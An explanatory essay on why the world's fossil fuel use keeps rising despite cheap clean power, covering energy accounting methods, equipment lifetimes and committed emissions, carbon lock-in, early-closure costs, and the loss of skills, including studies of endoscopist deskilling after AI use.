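New solar plants now generate electricity more cheaply than new fossil-fuel plants, yet the world used more coal, oil and gas in 2025 than in any previous year. Evans and Nam (2026), in *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source*, report that fossil fuels supplied 86.2 percent of the world's energy that year. The figure comes from the Energy Institute's widely used annual statistics and is the lowest share in that data. The International Energy Agency puts the share at about 80 percent. The gap between the two estimates is larger than the fall in the Institute's figure since 1986, when it was 91 percent.

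### How statisticians count energy

Both organisations measure primary energy, meaning the energy in coal, sunlight and other sources before anyone turns it into electricity, petrol or useful heat. Statisticians measure coal's primary energy as the heat it gives off when it burns. Solar panels and wind turbines burn nothing, so statisticians need a convention for comparing them with fuels.

The Energy Institute used to count solar electricity as the amount of fuel that power stations would have burned to generate it. Ritchie and Rosado (2026) explain in *How primary energy is measured has changed across our charts* that this "substitution method" was based on the assumption that power stations turn about 40 percent of their fuel's energy into electricity, so 100 terawatt-hours of solar electricity counted as 250. In 2025, the Institute switched to the "physical energy content" method, which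 the IEA also uses, and it now counts 100 terawatt-hours of solar electricity as 100.

The choice of accounting method greatly changes solar power's apparent size. DieselNet's *Energy Institute releases 2026 Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) gives the world's solar output in 2025 as 10.12 exajoules, or about 2,800 terawatt-hours. That is 1.7 percent of a world supply of just over 600 exajoules. The old method would divide the output by 0.4, giving 25.3 exajoules and a share of almost 4 percent. Also recounting wind, hydropower and nuclear power this way lowers the fossil share for 2025 from 86 percent to about 80 percent. The last fossil share that the Energy Institute published under the old method was 81.5 percent, for 2023.

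The current method favors nuclear power because it counts the heat from the reactor, which is about three times the electricity the plant produces. Nuclear and solar power each generated a little under 9 percent of the world's electricity in 2025, but the Institute's tables list nuclear as 5.2 percent of energy supply, three times solar's share.

The IEA's fossil share is lower because it counts the firewood, charcoal and crop waste that many poorer households use for cooking and heating, while the Institute counts only commercially traded fuels. In the IEA's *Key World Energy Statistics 2020* (2020), biofuels and waste of all kinds made up 9.3 percent of the world's energy in 2018.

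| Method | Solar and wind power | Household firewood | Fossil share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Institute, current | Electricity generated | Left out | 86.2% (2025) |
| Energy Institute, former | Fuel needed to generate the same electricity | Left out | 81.5% (2023) |
| IEA | Electricity generated | Included | About 80% (2025) |

The IEA and the Institute agree closely on how much fossil fuel the world uses. Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026) gives the IEA's total for 2025 as 655 exajoules, and 80 percent of that is 524 exajoules. Multiplying the Institute's total by its fossil share gives about 520 exajoules.

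### The primary energy fallacy

Clean sources could replace the 86 percent that fossil fuels supply without providing another 520 exajoules a year. Much of the energy in a fuel escapes as waste heat, and a replacement that produces little waste heat does not have to make up for that loss. Energy analysts call the assumption that all 520 exajoules must be replaced the primary energy fallacy.

Ritchie and Rosado give the example of a coal plant, a gas plant and a solar farm that each generate one unit of electricity. The coal plant burns about three units of fuel and the gas plant about two, so coal makes up half of the primary energy, gas a third and solar a sixth, although each supplies a third of the electricity. Closing both fossil plants would remove five units of primary energy, but two more units of solar electricity would replace their output, leaving aside storage for the night.

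Cars waste even more energy. Evans and Nam cite an estimate that of every 105 units of energy used in the world's transport, almost all of it from oil, only 20 move people or goods. According to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), an electric car needs less than a third of the energy a combustion-engine car does.

In 2026, the IEA began estimating "useful energy", the motion, heat, cooling and other services that equipment delivers. It estimates that the world used 670 exajoules of primary energy in 2025 (slightly more than its earlier estimate), of which about 470 reached final users and about 275 became useful energy (van der Leun 2026, *Useful energy demand (IEA)*). About 59 percent was therefore wasted, a little less than the two-thirds that the Institute and many clean-energy advocates cite. The IEA has to model useful energy because nobody meters it.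 Van der Leun notes that even this measure can exaggerate what people need, because it counts all the energy that moves a heavy car on a short trip that someone could have made by electric bicycle.

Replacing fossil fuels looks easier without the fallacy that all the energy they contain must be replaced, but how much easier depends on the use. The savings are large where an engine or power station turns heat into motion, because much of the heat is wasted. Industrial furnaces waste less because they use the heat directly. Making jet fuel from electricity takes more energy than the finished fuel contains, so replacing oil this way would take more energy than the oil provided. Chemical companies also use oil and gas as raw materials for plastics and fertiliser, and more efficient motors don't reduce that demand. Electric cars need less energy to run, but manufacturers still have to build one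 for each petrol car replaced.

### A falling share of a growing total

In 2025, renewables other than hydropower added 3.3 exajoules to the world's energy supply, according to the Institute's figures. Oil added 2.5, gas 2.4 and coal 1.1. It was the first time outside a recession that renewables had grown by more than any single fossil fuel, but the three fossil fuels together still grew by 6.0 exajoules. Under the old substitution method, renewables would have grown by about 8 exajoules, more than the three fossil fuels combined, but the increase in fossil fuel use would still have been 6.0 exajoules.

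The IEA also reports that the use of all three fuels rose, but its estimate of the combined increase is only slightly more than half as large. According to its *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026), total energy demand grew by 8 exajoules in 2025, and fossil fuels accounted for 41 percent of that growth, or about 3.3 exajoules.

Fossil fuels' share of the world's energy can fall even as the world uses much more of them. According to the IEA, they supplied 86.7 percent of the world's energy in 1973 and 81.3 percent in 2018. Over the same period, the amount of fossil energy the world depended on rose from about 221 exajoules to 486, because total energy use more than doubled.

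The Institute's figures show that even fossil fuels' share has fallen slowly. Nuclear power had helped bring it down to 91 percent by 1986, but the Chernobyl disaster that year halted much of the nuclear expansion. The share of clean sources began to rise again only in the past decade. In that time, wind and solar output grew fivefold from a small base, while coal use rose 6 percent, oil use 9 percent and gas use 21 percent.

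Ember, a think tank that promotes clean energy, reports in its *Energy Institute Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) that oil met 61 percent of the growth in the world's energy supply between 1966 and 1975. Growth in oil use slowed sharply in the decade after the price shocks of the 1970s, and in later decades coal and then gas and renewables contributed more. But oil use kept rising, reaching a record 103 million barrels a day in 2025. Analysts thought coal use might have peaked in 2014, but by 2025 it was 2.8 percent higher than in 2014.

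The IEA estimates that solar panels, wind turbines, nuclear plants, electric cars and heat pumps installed since 2019 avoided more than 35 exajoules of fossil fuel demand in 2025, or about 7 percent of fossil fuel use. The avoided coal alone was more than India burns in a year. Like McFarland's estimate for CFCs, this one depends on a guess about what people would otherwise have used. It is good evidence that clean technologies have slowed the growth of fossil fuel use, but they have not reversed it.

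### Addition or replacement

Scholars disagree about whether new energy sources replace old ones or just add to them. In *More and More and More* (2024), the historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz argues that new fuels often increased demand for older materials, contrary to the usual story that coal replaced wood and oil replaced coal. Coal mines needed huge amounts of timber to hold up their tunnels, and the oil industry needed steel made with coal for its wells, pipelines and tankers. On this view, the world has never given up a major fuel, so it is a mistake to treat the next energy transition as a repeat of earlier ones.

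Vaclav Smil stresses that the energy mix changes slowly. He estimates that coal took about sixty years to grow from 5 percent of the world's energy to half. Whether wind and solar power have together reached 5 percent depends on how energy is counted. They made up 3.3 percent in 2025 under the Institute's current method, but would have made up more than 7 percent under the old one.

Other analysts agree that coal, oil and gas were successive additions to the energy supply, but think the pattern is changing. *Chart of the month* (2026), from DNV, a Norwegian company that assesses energy projects, argues that clean energy now meets all the growth in demand and is starting to take market share from fossil fuels. The consultancy Kearney makes a similar argument in the Institute's review, but acknowledges that every energy source reached a record in 2025.

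DNV's description fits electricity much better than energy as a whole. Renewables and nuclear power met all the growth in the world's electricity use in 2025. The IEA found that coal generation fell for the first time since 2019, excluding the Covid-19 slump, and that total fossil generation fell slightly. For energy as a whole, low-carbon sources met nearly 60 percent of growth by the IEA's count and under 40 percent by the Institute's, and fossil fuels met the rest.

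Even in electricity, a one-year change in coal use is weak evidence of a lasting trend. Coal-fired generation fell by 3 percent in India, but mostly because an early and heavy monsoon reduced the need for cooling and filled hydropower reservoirs. American coal use rose by 10 percent when gas became more expensive and power companies switched back to coal. Coal use can also shift between industries. Chinese steel and cement makers used less coal in 2025, but chemical companies used more, so the country's total stayed about the same.

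Ember reports that solar power went from 3 percent of Pakistan's electricity to 22 percent in four years, and that the government cancelled shipments of liquefied gas due in 2026 and 2027. But the sellers can offer those shipments to other countries, perhaps at a lower price. A country that replaces gas reduces world gas use only if other buyers do not take all the gas it gives up.

The most important question in the dispute is whether clean sources can grow by more each year than total demand does. Fressoz and Smil are right that this has not happened for energy as a whole, but their opponents can argue that this could change quickly. Solar output grew by 30 percent in 2025. At that rate, it would add nearly 7 exajoules in 2029 alone, more than fossil fuels added in 2025, and each exajoule of solar could displace two or three of fuel. Kearney warns that grids and storage are not expanding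 as fast as generation, so such growth may not last. Still, the historical pattern comes from fuels that had to be dug up and burned, so it is weaker evidence about solar panels, a manufactured product whose price has fallen so much.

### Where substitutes exist

Power stations are the easiest large users of fossil fuels to replace, because their customers can keep the same appliances. Yet fossil fuels still generate more than half of the world's electricity. Coal supplied 33.8 percent in 2025, just ahead of all renewables combined at 33.6 percent. The IEA expects renewables and nuclear power to supply half of the total by 2030, according to the trade publication REGlobal, but it expects coal to remain the largest single source.

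Cars are changing quickly too. About a quarter of the new cars sold in 2025 were electric. The share was more than half in China, and battery cars made up 96 percent of sales in Norway. Most cars on the world's roads still burn oil, but Chinese consumption of petrol and diesel has fallen for two years. Now that cars have a good substitute for oil, their use of it is no longer growing much. The IEA attributes the growth in oil demand in 2025 to petrochemicals and aviation, which do not yet have a good substitute.

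Coal is hard to replace in steelmaking because it heats the blast furnace and is made into coke, which removes the oxygen from iron ore. An electric furnace can melt scrap without coal, but there is not enough scrap to meet the world's demand for steel. Hydrogen can also remove the oxygen from ore, but making it without fossil fuels is expensive and few steelworks can use it.

Cement is often listed with steel as a difficult industry, though much of the difficulty is in cutting emissions rather than replacing fossil fuels. A kiln must reach about 1,450°C, and its operator can burn waste or wood for part of that heat. The limestone inside gives off carbon dioxide whatever the fuel, so a cement company could stop using fossil fuels and still have more than half of its emissions.

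Fertiliser makers mostly get hydrogen from natural gas and combine it with nitrogen from the air to make ammonia. They can also get hydrogen by splitting water with electricity, usually at a higher cost. The ammonia would be identical, so farmers would pay more but would not have to change their methods. In that respect fertiliser resembles leaded petrol, but far more depends on it, because crops grown with synthetic nitrogen feed close to half of the world's people. An abrupt loss of gas, before companies had built enough plants to make hydrogen without it, would threaten the food supply.

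Batteries are too heavy for long flights. A kilogram of jet fuel holds about 12 kilowatt-hours of energy, roughly fifty times as much as a kilogram of today's batteries. Electric motors waste less energy than jet engines, but the savings are far too small to make up the difference. Existing aircraft can burn fuel made from plants, or from hydrogen and carbon dioxide, but both kinds are scarce and cost considerably more than ordinary jet fuel.

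*IEA*, an article on the climate news platform We Don't Have Time, reports that electricity provides 23 percent of the energy that final users consume. It cites an International Energy Agency estimate that existing technologies could cost-effectively raise this share to about 33 percent at 2025 prices. Cheaper equipment would make a higher share cost-effective, but at those prices about two-thirds of final energy would still come in other forms, mostly fuels.

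### When use might fall

Evans (2026), in *IEA*, reports that the IEA now thinks global carbon dioxide emissions might have peaked in 2025. One reason for caution is that the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for much of the Gulf's oil and gas, closed in February 2026. A shortage can reduce fuel use for a year or two without ending the demand, and some of the lost use may return when shipments resume. But the IEA also says many governments have responded by promoting electricity and domestic energy, which could make part of the fall permanent.

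The IEA's forecasts depend heavily on what governments do. Evans and Nam (2025), in *IEA*, describe a scenario based on governments' stated policies, in which coal use was already at or near its peak, oil would peak around 2030 and gas by 2035. The IEA's main scenarios have changed little since then. Another scenario includes only policies already in force, and Lichtenberg (2025), in *IEA heralds ‘the Age of Electricity’*, reports that the agency warned oil might not peak in 2030.

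Even if fossil fuel use peaked in 2025, it grew for about four decades after nuclear power had taken a noticeable share of the market. Rivals can be better in some of a general-purpose technology's largest uses without reducing its total use, as long as demand grows and other uses have no good substitute. A peak would also not end dependence quickly. The IEA expects renewables to become the world's largest energy source only in the early 2040s. Fossil fuel use would take about 70 years to halve if it fell by 1 percent a year from its 2025 level, and about 23 years if it fell by 3 percent a year.

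## How equipment lifetimes limit the speed of change

Drivers who would prefer an electric car often keep their petrol one until it wears out. Most owners of boilers, furnaces and power plants do the same, so people can go on using an old technology long after a better one goes on sale. The simplest model of this delay assumes that every machine lasts L years, that the machines in use are evenly spread across all ages, and that from today every buyer chooses the substitute. Each year the oldest 1/L of the machines wear out, so after t years:

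share still using the old technology = 1 − t/L

In a fleet of cars that last 16 years, half still burn petrol after 8 years, and the last petrol car goes after 16.

Buyers rarely all switch at once. If cars last 16 years and electric cars' share of sales rises steadily from zero to 100 percent over ten years, then after eight years electric cars make up 80 percent of sales but only 20 percent of the fleet. Petrol cars fall to half of the fleet after 13 years, and the last ones, sold in year 10, stay on the road until year 26.

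Growth adds to the delay because a growing fleet has a larger share of young cars, so a smaller share wears out each year. The table shows the fleet after eight years, with growth of zero or 3 percent a year.

| How buyers switch | Growth of the fleet | Petrol share of the fleet | Petrol cars in use (100 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | None | 50% | 50 |
| All at once | 3% a year | 44% | 56 |
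| Over ten years | None | 80% | 80 |
| Over ten years | 3% a year | 77% | 97 |

In the last case, the number of petrol cars keeps rising for almost four years after electric cars go on sale. After eight years, drivers own nearly as many petrol cars as at the start, although their share of all cars has fallen by almost a quarter.

Resale abroad can make one country's progress look faster than the world's. If a rich country exports its petrol cars when they are ten years old, its fleet could be free of them in ten years instead of 16, but each car would run for another six years abroad. These exports may slightly reduce world petrol use if the foreign buyers would otherwise have kept driving older petrol cars, but they prolong it if the buyers would otherwise have bought new electric ones.

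### How long things last

Estimates of equipment life come mostly from climate research. *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) bases its estimates on how long owners have kept equipment in the past. *Carbon Lock-In* (Seto, Davis and colleagues, 2016) covers buildings and cities, and *A steep decline in coal emissions is essential to reach our climate goals* (IEA, 2022) covers heavy industry. The table adds rough estimates for phones, AI chips and home boilers.

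| Equipment | Typical life | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | 2 to 4 years | Rough estimate |
| AI chip | 3 to 6 years | Rough estimate |
| Car | 15 years | Tong and colleagues |
| Home boiler | 15 years | Rough estimate |
| Power plant or industrial boiler | 40 years | Tong and colleagues |
| Blast furnace or cement kiln | 40 years, with a major refurbishment after about 25 | IEA |
| Building | 20 to 30 years in China, over 100 in Australia | Seto and colleagues |
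| Street layout | Hundreds of years, sometimes thousands | Seto and colleagues |

Estimates of equipment lifetimes vary by source. *A dataset for climate, land, energy and water systems modelling* (2025), which covers Laos, assumes 60 years for a coal plant and 30 for a gas plant, wind turbine or large solar plant.

The short lifetimes in the table are a poor guide to when the equipment would fail. Seto and colleagues note that people replace phones and computers that still work well because they have incentives to upgrade. Data centres retire AI chips largely because newer ones do more work with the same electricity. If manufacturers stopped making new chips, data centres would probably run the old ones for longer.

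Rapid growth also makes the stock of chips younger than the simple model assumes. Suppose chips last five years and sales stop. If the chips' ages were evenly spread, half of the computing capacity would still be running after two and a half years. If capacity had been doubling every year before sales stopped, about 85 percent would still be running.

Power plants show the same effect. If plants lasted 40 years and their ages were evenly spread, the average plant would be 20 years old. Tong and colleagues found that in 2018 the average coal plant was 11.1 years old in China and 12.2 in India, but 32.8 in the European Union and 39.6 in the United States. With a 40-year life, the average Chinese plant therefore had about 29 years left, while many American plants were already more than 40 years old.

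### Why networks and streets outlast machines

A city replaces its buildings one at a time, and each new building has to fit the existing streets, pipes and neighbouring plots. The street plan can therefore survive after every original building has gone, much as the standard railway gauge has outlived the first track and trains. The street plan also affects how people travel, so in a suburb where shops and jobs are far from homes, a household that scraps its car will probably buy another.

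Seto and colleagues describe a similar layering within a building. Owners replace boilers and air conditioners fairly often, insulation and windows less often, and walls and basements rarely, and they can't easily change which way the building faces. Together these features determine how much heat the building needs. A building with a well-designed shell needs little or no heating even in the coldest climates. Switching a badly insulated house to a boiler that uses a different fuel doesn't reduce the heat the house loses.

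Fuel networks last partly because they serve machines of many ages, so a filling station still has customers when its oldest cars are scrapped. As the number of petrol cars falls, fewer drivers share the station's fixed costs, and it may close while some of them still need it. A fuel network can therefore delay a change at first and speed it up near the end.

### Committed emissions

Climate researchers use the stock model to estimate "committed emissions", the carbon dioxide that existing equipment would release if its owners ran it for its normal lifetime. They list the equipment in use, work out how many years each item has left, and multiply that number by its yearly emissions. A 15-year-old coal plant that normally lasts 40 years has 25 years left, so if it emits 5 million tonnes a year, its committed emissions are 125 million tonnes.

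Davis, Caldeira and Matthews (2010), in *Future CO2 Emissions and Climate Change from Existing Energy Infrastructure*, estimated that existing equipment worldwide would emit 496 billion tonnes of CO2 between 2010 and 2060, with a range of 282 billion to 701 billion. They estimated that these emissions would bring average warming to about 1.3°C.

Tong and colleagues estimated that equipment in use at the end of 2018 would emit 658 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over the rest of its life. Power plants and other electricity equipment accounted for 358 billion tonnes, industry for 162 billion and transport for 64 billion. Industry and road transport each emitted about 6 billion tonnes in 2018, but industry's expected future emissions were much higher because its equipment lasts about three times as long as a car. Power plants that companies had proposed or begun building would add 188 billion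 tonnes, bringing the total to 846 billion.

Total emissions depend heavily on how long equipment is assumed to last. Seto and colleagues report an earlier estimate for power plants alone of 98 billion tonnes with a 20-year life, 307 billion with 40 years and 578 billion with 60. Tripling the life from 20 years to 60 multiplies the emissions by almost six because many existing plants are already about 20 years old or older. *Forecasting coal power plant retirement ages and lock-in with random forest regression* (2023) forecasts a retirement age for each coal-fired unit instead of assuming 40 years for all of them.

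In 2022, the United Nations climate panel, the IPCC, gave almost the same totals as Tong and colleagues: 660 billion tonnes from existing equipment, counting from 2018, and 850 billion with planned power plants included. The range for existing equipment was 460 billion to 890 billion. The amount the world can emit without passing 1.5°C has shrunk to 170 billion tonnes, about four years of current emissions, according to Future Earth's *Global Carbon Budget* (2025).

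Fossil emissions reached a record of about 38 billion tonnes in 2025, so they totalled at most 305 billion tonnes from 2018 to 2025. Even if equipment already in use in 2018 had produced all of that, about 355 billion tonnes of the IPCC's central estimate for that equipment would remain, twice the budget for 1.5°C. The true figure is higher because newer equipment produced some of those emissions and also has years left to run.

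Estimates of committed emissions project what would happen if owners ran their equipment for its usual lifetime, which they are not obliged to do. The estimates are most useful for showing which kinds of equipment would delay change the longest. Most petrol cars would be gone within two decades of a ban on new ones, but many of China's existing coal plants would run into the late 2040s even if new plants were banned.

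### Carbon lock-in

Equipment is harder for owners to retire early when it is part of a larger system. *Understanding carbon lock-in* (Unruh, 2000) argues that industrial countries became tied to fossil fuels because technologies and institutions developed together. Unruh calls the combination a "techno-institutional complex". For cars, it includes the vehicles, roads and service stations, and the companies and public bodies that run them. Unlike Arthur's model of lock-in, Unruh's gives governments a large role, since they build the roads and often subsidise the fuel.

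Unruh considers lock-in persistent but not permanent. Even the petrol engine seemed the least promising way to power a carriage in 1885, because it was noisy, dirty, complicated and dangerous. But petrol was very cheap because refiners produced it as an unwanted by-product of kerosene, and mass production later lowered the price of the cars. In a follow-up paper, Unruh suggests that countries may need a push from outside the system to escape lock-in.

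Seto and colleagues divide carbon lock-in into three kinds:

- **Physical:** long-lived equipment, buildings and networks, including pipelines and refineries that would be worth little without fossil fuels.
- **Institutional:** laws, regulations and public bodies that favour the existing system.
- **Behavioural:** habits and social norms, such as driving to work.

Institutional lock-in is usually deliberate, even though chance may decide which technology becomes dominant. Companies that profit from the existing rules spend some of their profits defending them. A pipeline owner burns little fuel but has as much reason to oppose a phase-out as a power plant owner, because the pipeline has few other uses.

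France and Britain show how much institutions can matter. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, France invested heavily in nuclear power, which rose from 25 percent of its electricity in 1980 to 75 percent in 2012. Britain's nuclear share rose only from 12 percent to 19 percent. Power plants last about as long in both countries, so equipment life can't explain the difference. But institutions are only part of the explanation, because Britain had far more coal, oil and gas of its own.

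Infrastructure, rules and habits can reinforce one another. A commuter may be ready to give up a car after 15 years, but the suburb still has no railway, the planning rules still require parking spaces, and the neighbours still drive. Replacing the petrol car with an electric one avoids most of these obstacles, which is one reason electric cars have spread faster than car-free suburbs.

### Ways to go faster

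Owners can modify equipment, use it less or close it early.

Retrofitting works best when only one part of a machine needs to change. Most old cars needed no modification when leaded petrol was phased out. Capturing carbon dioxide from a coal plant is much harder. In 2022, the IEA counted five projects that captured carbon from coal use and another 23 in development. Together they would capture about 40 million tonnes a year, less than 0.3 percent of coal's emissions. Any plan for heavy industry also has to fit its refurbishment schedule. About 60 percent of the world's steel plants and half of its cement kilns face an investment decision in the 2020s, and an owner who rebuilds a coal-fired furnace has a strong reason to keep it for another 15 years or more.

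Running equipment less reduces emissions without scrapping anything. Tong and colleagues calculate that lowering the utilization rate of power plants and factories by 9 percentage points cuts committed emissions about as much as shortening their lives by five years. In an IEA scenario where governments keep all their climate pledges, 60 percent of the emission cuts from existing coal plants come from running them less and 33 percent from closing them early. But running plants less does little to end dependence. People may still need a coal plant that runs only on dark, windless days, so somebody has to maintain it, staff it and keep it supplied with coal.

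Closing a power plant early can cost its owner more than the loss recorded in the accounts. Suppose a one-gigawatt coal plant costs $2 billion and lasts 40 years. To recover that cost with 7 percent interest, the owner must earn about $150 million a year on top of running costs. If the government closes the plant after 20 years, an accountant who spread the original cost evenly over the plant's life would record a loss of $1 billion. But the owner loses 20 annual payments of $150 million, worth about $1.6 billion on the day of closure at the same interest rate. This is well over half the original cost because the early payments go mostly toward interest.

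The country as a whole loses less than the owner. Suppose the plant's fuel and upkeep cost 3 cents per kilowatt-hour and customers pay 6.2 cents, which also covers the owner's capital. If new solar plants replace it at 4.3 cents, customers save about $90 million a year, worth $950 million over the 20 years. The country still has a net loss of about $640 million, because it pays 4.3 cents for electricity the old plant could have supplied for 3. This is about $13 for each tonne of carbon dioxide avoided, before adding the cost of storage or subtracting the benefit of cleaner air.

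The example also shows why cheap solar power doesn't automatically close coal plants. A new solar plant can undercut a new coal plant if it costs less than building and running the coal plant. To undercut an existing coal plant, it has to cost less than running that plant alone, because the owner has already paid to build it.

Equipment with a short life can still be expensive to retire early, and for cars it is usually cheaper to wait until they wear out. Seto and colleagues cite estimates that a carbon price of up to $100 a tonne would make it worthwhile to replace a coal plant early, but that a petrol car would require a price above $1,000. Tong and colleagues' valuations of existing equipment show a similar contrast. Power and industrial equipment was worth about $5 trillion, or roughly $10 for each tonne of its committed emissions. Transport equipment was worth nearly three times as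 much and had far lower committed emissions, so its value was about $230 a tonne.

For power plants, much of the difficulty is deciding who bears the loss. The IEA estimated in 2022 that owners had yet to recover more than $1 trillion from existing coal plants. Long contracts also protect many plants, including about half of Vietnam's coal fleet. IEA's *Accelerating Just Transitions for the Coal Sector* lists buyouts, auctions and carbon prices among the ways to speed up closures. Cheaper loans could also help. If a $2 billion plant earned $189 million a year above its running costs, it would pay for itself in 20 years at 7 percent interest but in 14 years at 4 percent. The IEA estimates that a three-point reduction outside China would let owners retire or convert a third of the world's coal fleet within ten years. Once a plant has paid for itself, closing it costs the owner only future profits,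 though the owner may still resist.

### Fast conversions and long lives

Wartime conversion is the usual evidence that equipment lifetimes don't set a hard limit on the speed of change. American factories made more than three million cars in 1941. The government stopped civilian production in February 1942, and within months carmakers were making military vehicles, weapons and aircraft parts. They kept their buildings, workers and many of their machine tools, so their output changed long before their equipment would have worn out.

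The war had much less effect on the cars people already owned. Nearly 30 million were on American roads, and most stayed in use, though people drove them less because the government rationed petrol and tyres. Carmakers returned to civilian production in 1945, and driving soon recovered. The episode is good evidence that a government can redirect new production quickly, but it provides little evidence about replacing machines that households depend on.

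France's nuclear programme is a better test because the change lasted. Most of the rise in nuclear power's share came between 1980 and 1990. If fossil-fuel plants had closed only after 40 years of service, about a quarter of them would have closed in that decade. France moved faster by running its coal and oil plants less and by meeting rising demand with new reactors. It could do this because it had a working substitute and a state-owned power company ready to build it.

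Factory capacity also limits the speed of change. A country with 160 million cars that last 16 years buys 10 million a year. To replace them all in eight years, it would need 20 million a year. For the eight years after that, hardly anyone would need a new car, and most of the factories would stand idle. Investors who foresee this may refuse to build the extra factories unless the government pays for them or the surplus cars can be exported.

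Equipment can also last longer than expected. America's small piston aircraft are about 50 years old on average, and its coal plants have passed the 40-year lifetime that researchers usually assume. Owners keep old equipment when repairs cost less than a replacement, and a ban on new sales can encourage repair if the substitute is expensive or unavailable. After the United States cut off trade with Cuba in the early 1960s, Cubans could no longer buy new American cars. They kept many of the old ones running for more than half a century, often with improvised parts and engines from other vehicles.

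## Loss of the skills that older methods need

Cubans could keep their old American cars running because local mechanics knew how to repair them. Societies can lose such knowledge when people forget it through disuse, when newcomers never learn it, or when the teachers, workshops and jobs that passed it on disappear.

Someone who was once expert in an older method may need only a refresher, while a newcomer needs a full course. If nobody is left to teach the method, somebody has to work it out again. Cuba's return to oxen in the 1990s was easier because some older farmers still knew how to train the animals.

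*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, uses "deskilling" only for the loss of a skill that someone once had. In principle, this loss is the easiest to remedy, by restoring the practice that the tool displaced. It is also the easiest to notice because the person's test results get worse, whereas someone who never learned the skill has no earlier results to compare.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

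Tacit knowledge is know-how that people cannot fully put into words. In 1995, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that designing nuclear weapons depends on it. Designers at American weapons laboratories told them that the work required judgement, which they had learned from experienced colleagues and from comparing test explosions with predictions. If design and testing stopped for long enough, the last people with this judgement would retire. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggested that nuclear weapons could then be "uninvented" in a limited sense, even if all the documents survived.

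Part of the evidence for the importance of tacit knowledge is that building a bomb remained hard for later programmes, even when they had help. Some British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first bombs, but Britain still needed almost six years, from January 1947 to October 1952, to build and test its own. Los Alamos had tested a bomb 27 months after opening. The comparison is rough because Britain had less money and had to build its own plutonium plants. Britain also succeeded, so losing tacit knowledge may only delay a country that is determined to recover it.

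In the 2000s, the United States needed more of a secret nuclear warhead material, code-named Fogbank, but had lost part of the knowledge needed to make it. The government had last made Fogbank in the 1980s and had kept few records, and almost everyone who knew the process had left. The first new batches failed. Engineers eventually discovered that the modern plant was removing an impurity that the material needed. The original workers had not known about the impurity, so even perfect notes from them would have left it out.

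Celestial navigation was much easier to bring back. The US Navy stopped teaching officers to find their position from the stars in the 2000s, when satellite navigation had made the skill seem unnecessary. It resumed the training for ship navigators in 2011 and at the Naval Academy in 2015, partly because an enemy might jam or hack the satellites. The Navy had lost some of its own teachers, but the method was fully written down and the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it.

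### What pilots forget

Some skills fade faster than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, by Casner, Geven and colleagues, studied airline pilots who spend most of a flight supervising automatic systems. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, 16 pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation switched off, while the researchers counted serious errors in speed, altitude and course.

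The pilots in the study could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. According to slides from NASA, well-learned hand-eye skills last without regular practice, but the ability to recall procedures and reason through steps does not. The study was small, and nobody had tested the pilots before they began relying on automation, so it cannot show how much skill each of them had lost.

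Some skills are hard to keep because people almost never need them. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, notes that soldiers must stay ready for tasks they may never perform for real in their careers.

### Endoscopists and AI

The most widely cited evidence that AI causes deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera. One measure of an endoscopist's skill is the share of patients in whom they find an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. AI systems can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

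Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI assistance in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared 795 examinations from the three months before its introduction with 648 examinations from non-AI days in the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

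The fall has several possible explanations besides lost skill. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors were busier and may have been seeing different patients. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long doctors spent looking. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this an important gap because the time spent looking can strongly affect detection.

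The rate on days with AI was 25.3 percent, also below the 28.4 percent the doctors had achieved before they had AI. The AI may have only partly made up for a loss of skill, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Most of the fall came from five female doctors, whose rate dropped from 37.5 percent to 22.4 percent. The 14 men's rate went from 25.2 percent to 22.4 percent, which could be chance. The women may have been lucky in the first period, which would explain part of their drop.

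*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the doctors found about as many advanced adenomas as before, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who were used to AI became less focused and motivated when working without it. If so, they still had the skill, and their performance should recover faster than if they had forgotten it.

A longer Norwegian trial found no deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so their rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

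| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the periods before and after AI in either Norwegian group. For the experienced doctors, the plausible range for the change in the odds of finding a polyp runs from a 24 percent fall to a 12 percent rise. A small loss is possible, but the 31 percent fall estimated in Poland is outside that range. Every doctor went through the phases in the same order, so other changes over time could have hidden an effect. The two studies did not come from rival teams, since Yuichi Mori worked on both.

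The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes another reassuring study, in which Okumura and colleagues followed more than 4,700 colonoscopies over three years. Doctors with high detection rates improved even when working without AI, and those with low rates stayed about the same. But the study covered a single centre, and its team included developers of the AI system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. The colonoscopy evidence is too weak to show that experienced doctors lose their skill within months.

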